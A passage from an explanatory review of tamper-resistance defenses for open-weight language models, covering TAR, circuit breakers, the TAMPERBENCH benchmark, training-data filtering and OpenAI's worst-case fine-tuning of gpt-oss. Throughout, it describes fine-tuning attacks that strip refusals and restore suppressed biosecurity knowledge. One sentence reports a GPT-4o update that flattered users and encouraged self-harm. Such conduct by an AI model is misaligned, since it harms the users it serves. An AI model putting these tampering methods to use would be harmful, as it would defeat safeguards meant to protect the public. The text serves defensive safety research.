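Most of this did not show up on MMLU, the measure of general ability in TAR's hazardous knowledge experiments, because a model can pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test and still be unable to write out a solution to a mathematics problem. A developer would be unlikely to release a model in this condition, however well it resisted tampering. Both TAR models also complied with harmful requests more often than the original, probably because the training had weakened the original's tendency to refuse.

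#### Where the protection came from

Qi and colleagues then asked why some attacks on TAR failed. They plotted the attacker's loss and found that it spiked in the first few steps, when the gradients, which determine how far each weight moves, were exceptionally large. They suspected that these early updates damaged the model so badly that the rest of the attack could not repair it. If they were right, TAR worked by disrupting the start of fine-tuning, and an attacker who avoided that disruption could still recover the knowledge.

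If this account is right, an attack that keeps the early updates small should work. They designed one, and the loss fell smoothly toward zero. The attack consistently recovered most of the model's biosecurity accuracy. The long plateau in the 2024 paper may therefore have come from a broken model rather than one that resisted learning.

A further experiment supports the view that the knowledge had remained. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on text from the retain set, which should contain none of the suppressed knowledge, and the model regained much of its biosecurity accuracy. This evidence is imperfect because the retain set could have included some relevant material. The TAR team had drawn the text from a collection filtered for biology and removed only what a language model had labeled as cellular biology. Still, the remaining material seems unlikely to have restored so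 much expert knowledge if the model had really lost it.

Some attacks remained harder against TAR, and Qi and colleagues allowed that such defenses may require more resources from attackers. They wanted developers to claim only what they had tested, and compared this with the rating of safes, where one standard certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

### The corrected paper

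Tamirisa and colleagues had posted three versions of their paper between August 1 and September 14, 2024. They replied in the fourth, dated February 10, 2025, attributing the discrepancies to the contaminated retain data and to a fault in how a software library handled random seeds. They retrained the models, ran each attack with three different seeds and reported consistent resistance to attacks of 500 steps. They published the paper that year at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

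| | 2024 text | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance claimed in the abstract | thousands of steps | hundreds of steps |
| Attacks on the biosecurity model | 28, mostly 1,000 steps, some 5,000 | 26, all 500 steps |
| Biosecurity accuracy after attack, TAR | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| The same without the first stage | 46.9% | 35.5% |
| Biosecurity accuracy after attack, RMU | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| MMLU with TAR | 54.9% | 54.7% |

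The abstract's conclusion also changed, from the claim that tamper-resistance is "a tractable problem" to the claim that progress on it is possible. The averages changed much less than the conclusion did, partly because the new attacks are shorter. Even with shorter attacks, RMU's figure rose, which suggests that some of the 2024 attacks were weaker than they should have been. The first stage, described as important in the 2024 text, turned out to make almost no difference to accuracy after attack, so whatever resistance TAR has comes from the simulated attacks.

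The correction addresses part of the criticism. Testing with three seeds is better than testing with one, but the paper still reports the average, whereas Qi and colleagues had argued for reporting the worst case. Twenty of the 26 attacks still use the same biology dataset. None of the 26 is the stabilized attack that Qi and colleagues had designed, which had worked most reliably on the earlier model, so the 35.2% does not show how the retrained model would fare against it.

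## Later tests and the debate over releasing weights, 2025 and 2026

Researchers had tested circuit breakers and TAR with different attacks, different measures of harm and very different amounts of attacker effort. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put both through the same tests. The benchmark first appeared in February 2026 and covers 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defense.

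### One benchmark for both defenses

The benchmark includes nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples, and two fine-tune it on harmless text, as an ordinary user might. The ninth is the embedding attack from the July 2024 re-test of circuit breakers, which does not change the weights. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, a program tried 40 combinations of settings. Hossain and colleagues then picked the most harmful result among those in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question. Without that condition, the search can produce a model that complies with every request but answers poorly. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% when the condition was removed.

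They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which gives each answer to a harmful request a score from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against it. The table compares three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Version | Worst harmfulness score after tampering | Refusals after malicious tampering | MMLU-Pro before tampering |
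|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 0.88 | 10% | about 45% |
| Circuit breakers | above 0.74 | about 9–13% | at least 40% |
| TAR | 0.76 | 38% | about 18% |

The tampered model refused about as rarely with circuit breakers as with no defense. This agrees with the TAR team's earlier result. Zou and colleagues had designed circuit breakers to stop jailbreaks rather than fine-tuning.

TAR did better, but few developers would accept the loss of general ability. The model's MMLU-Pro score was low partly because 22% of its responses lacked an answer letter, but when a language model graded the responses by their content, the score rose only to 24%. This loss of ability also makes the harmfulness score harder to interpret, because StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague and unconvincing answers, which a weakened model probably writes more often. The refusal rate is better evidence that some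 of the resistance is real.

A second automated grader gave TAR an average score of 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. That gap is much wider than the worst-case gap of 0.12, but an attacker can choose the attack that works best. Hossain and colleagues also trained three models with TAR. It lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two. A tuned version of TAR lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 against a deliberately weak attack that used few harmful examples and at most 64 steps. The same kind of attack at full strength raised every version's score to 0.82 or more.

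These tests cover only refusals, not TAR's unlearning, for which Tamirisa and colleagues had reported their strongest results. Most of the models have eight billion parameters or fewer, though a smaller trial gave no sign that size helps. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under one fine-tuning attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav) showed that methods without fine-tuning also weaken such safeguards, though they weakened TAR less than they weakened SEAM, its main rival in the study.

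### Mazeika's case for tamper-resistance

In his October 2024 talk, Mazeika called open-weight models "really great". He said they reduce the concentration of power, spread the benefits of AI and speed up academic research, including research on safety. He thought much of the work on jailbreak defenses would have been impossible without Meta's Llama models, because they gave researchers their first example of models that resisted such attacks. But he warned that publishing a model gives it to everyone, including "terrorist groups and death cults".

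Tamirisa and colleagues presented tamper-resistance as a way to ease this dilemma. If a safeguard survived fine-tuning, developers could keep releasing weights and regulators could ask them to use it. They also argued that tort law, which covers civil wrongs, requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If malicious users can easily adapt a model to cause critical harm, its developer may have failed in that duty and become liable.

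The legal argument gives developers a reason to want a working safeguard, but its strength depends on how well the safeguard works. It would be hard to blame a developer for leaving out a precaution that cuts the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half and fails under a determined attack. If no adequate precaution exists and the foreseeable harm is serious enough, reasonable care might also mean keeping the weights private, though Mazeika and his co-authors did not draw that conclusion.

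Mazeika also co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) with many others. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the report's statement that nobody can take back a model once its weights are public, a point the TAR team had also made. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. A safeguard in an open-weight model therefore has to withstand attacks invented after the model's release.

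Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defense can only make tampering "sufficiently onerous". Some of the people who built these defenses and some of those who attacked them agree on this point. The paper's co-authors include Dan Hendrycks, who advised the TAR project with Mazeika, Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the circuit breakers paper, and Peter Henderson, whose group re-tested TAR.

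### The case for openness

Casper and colleagues expect a good future with AI to include both open and closed models, and they do not conclude that developers should stop releasing weights. Open weights let more people study and adapt a model, and no single company controls who may use it. For example, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, outside researchers could do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Casper and colleagues also warn that keeping some models closed might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

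The history of circuit breakers and TAR supports the research argument for releasing weights. Schwinn and Geisler, Qi and colleagues, and Hossain and colleagues all used weights that the defenses' developers had published and found weaknesses that the developers had missed or underestimated. The original claims would have been much harder to check if those weights had stayed private.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The evidence is much less direct for catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon. Researchers rely on proxy tests, and it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that from closed ones.

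### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Circuit breakers and TAR are meant to suppress what a model has already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to keep a model from learning it. Their test case was biology with possible weapons uses.

Their full filter first searches every document for terms taken from WMDP's biosecurity forget set. Over 90% contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further checks. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it labels hazardous. Both stages together add less than 1% to the compute needed for training. In a stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training set, including many harmless ones.

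Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data, and then fine-tuned them on text about the subjects the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted learning those subjects for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text, over ten times as much as models with defenses added after training. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

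O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering mainly with circuit breakers. They left out TAR because it was expensive and delicate to train and had done poorly in earlier tests. Before any tampering, circuit breakers suppressed the hazardous knowledge about as well as filtering did. But fine-tuning on even ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid them, so an attacker could restore the knowledge without finding any hazardous data. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' biosecurity scores unchanged.

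Circuit breakers did help with a problem that filtering could not solve. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might, filtered models used it to answer well, but models with circuit breakers did not. Combining the two defenses also improved resistance to several other attacks. Every model still failed when the attack combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage.

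The evidence comes from fairly weak models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and they never trained any of the models to chat. They also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on those questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. Older WMDP results, including those for RMU and TAR, may have the same problem, since a score somewhat above 25% could reflect test-taking tricks rather than knowledge.

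Filtering does not seem to help with refusals. Other researchers had removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, which sometimes made their models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. If they are right, filtering could replace TAR's unlearning but not its protection of refusals. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot protect existing models.

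### Testing gpt-oss on the assumption that safeguards fail

OpenAI took another approach before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards and tried to find out how dangerous the resulting model would be. They fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models, imitating an attacker with strong technical knowledge and a computing budget of millions of dollars.

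Training that rewarded compliance cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's general ability. Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to perform as well as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it trained on hacking competitions. In biology it scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss matched or slightly outperformed the best open-weight models of the time. The cybersecurity training barely helped, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

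These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Such a test is useful even when the safeguard is poor, because it measures the capabilities an attacker would end up with. It also supports the kind of limited, checkable claim that Qi and colleagues had asked for when they urged developers to promise only what they had tested. But OpenAI was judging its own product, with some outside testing by the nonprofit SecureBio, and the training data and tools may have been too limited to show the worst case. Wallace and colleagues also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

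The conclusion depends on the models available in mid-2025. A developer who compares each new model with those already available can approve a long series of releases that each add a little risk, and Wallace and colleagues warned that such a series could push open models to a dangerous level. They expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach "High". They wrote that developers would probably need new methods to keep releases safe after that, and cited TAR as one example.

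The study also complicates the case for filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues take the mixed results as a sign that filtering's success may depend on how developers do it. Halving the text on a subject leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had tried to remove the subject altogether.

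Filtering may also do less against hacking than against biological misuse, because hacking draws on general skill with software. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss's failures in cybersecurity came mostly from general problems, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, rather than gaps in its knowledge of hacking. A model that overcomes those problems may get better at hacking even if its developer removes every text on the subject from its training data. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question for filtering, because the skills for attacking and defending computer systems overlap heavily.

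### What an attack costs

Resistance to 10,000 steps is weaker protection than it sounds, because steps are cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that even attacks of thousands of steps "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost about $102 if each GPU rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run many more.

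O'Brien and colleagues suggest that data could be the real obstacle, because good data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable help from experts. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues are less sure that this would stop anyone. The difficulty of getting data probably depends on the safeguard. An attacker who wants to teach a filtered model the missing science needs a large amount of specialist text. Removing refusals takes far less data, as the TAR team showed when they undid circuit breakers with a few hundred chats. The number of fine-tuning steps is therefore a poor measure of a safeguard's value unless the developer also reports what the attacker's data would cost.

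Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025, each from a different organization. Six mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens after tampering. Some developers may have done such work without publishing it. Casper and colleagues also point to weak incentives, since private companies gain little from developing safeguards that resist only some attacks.
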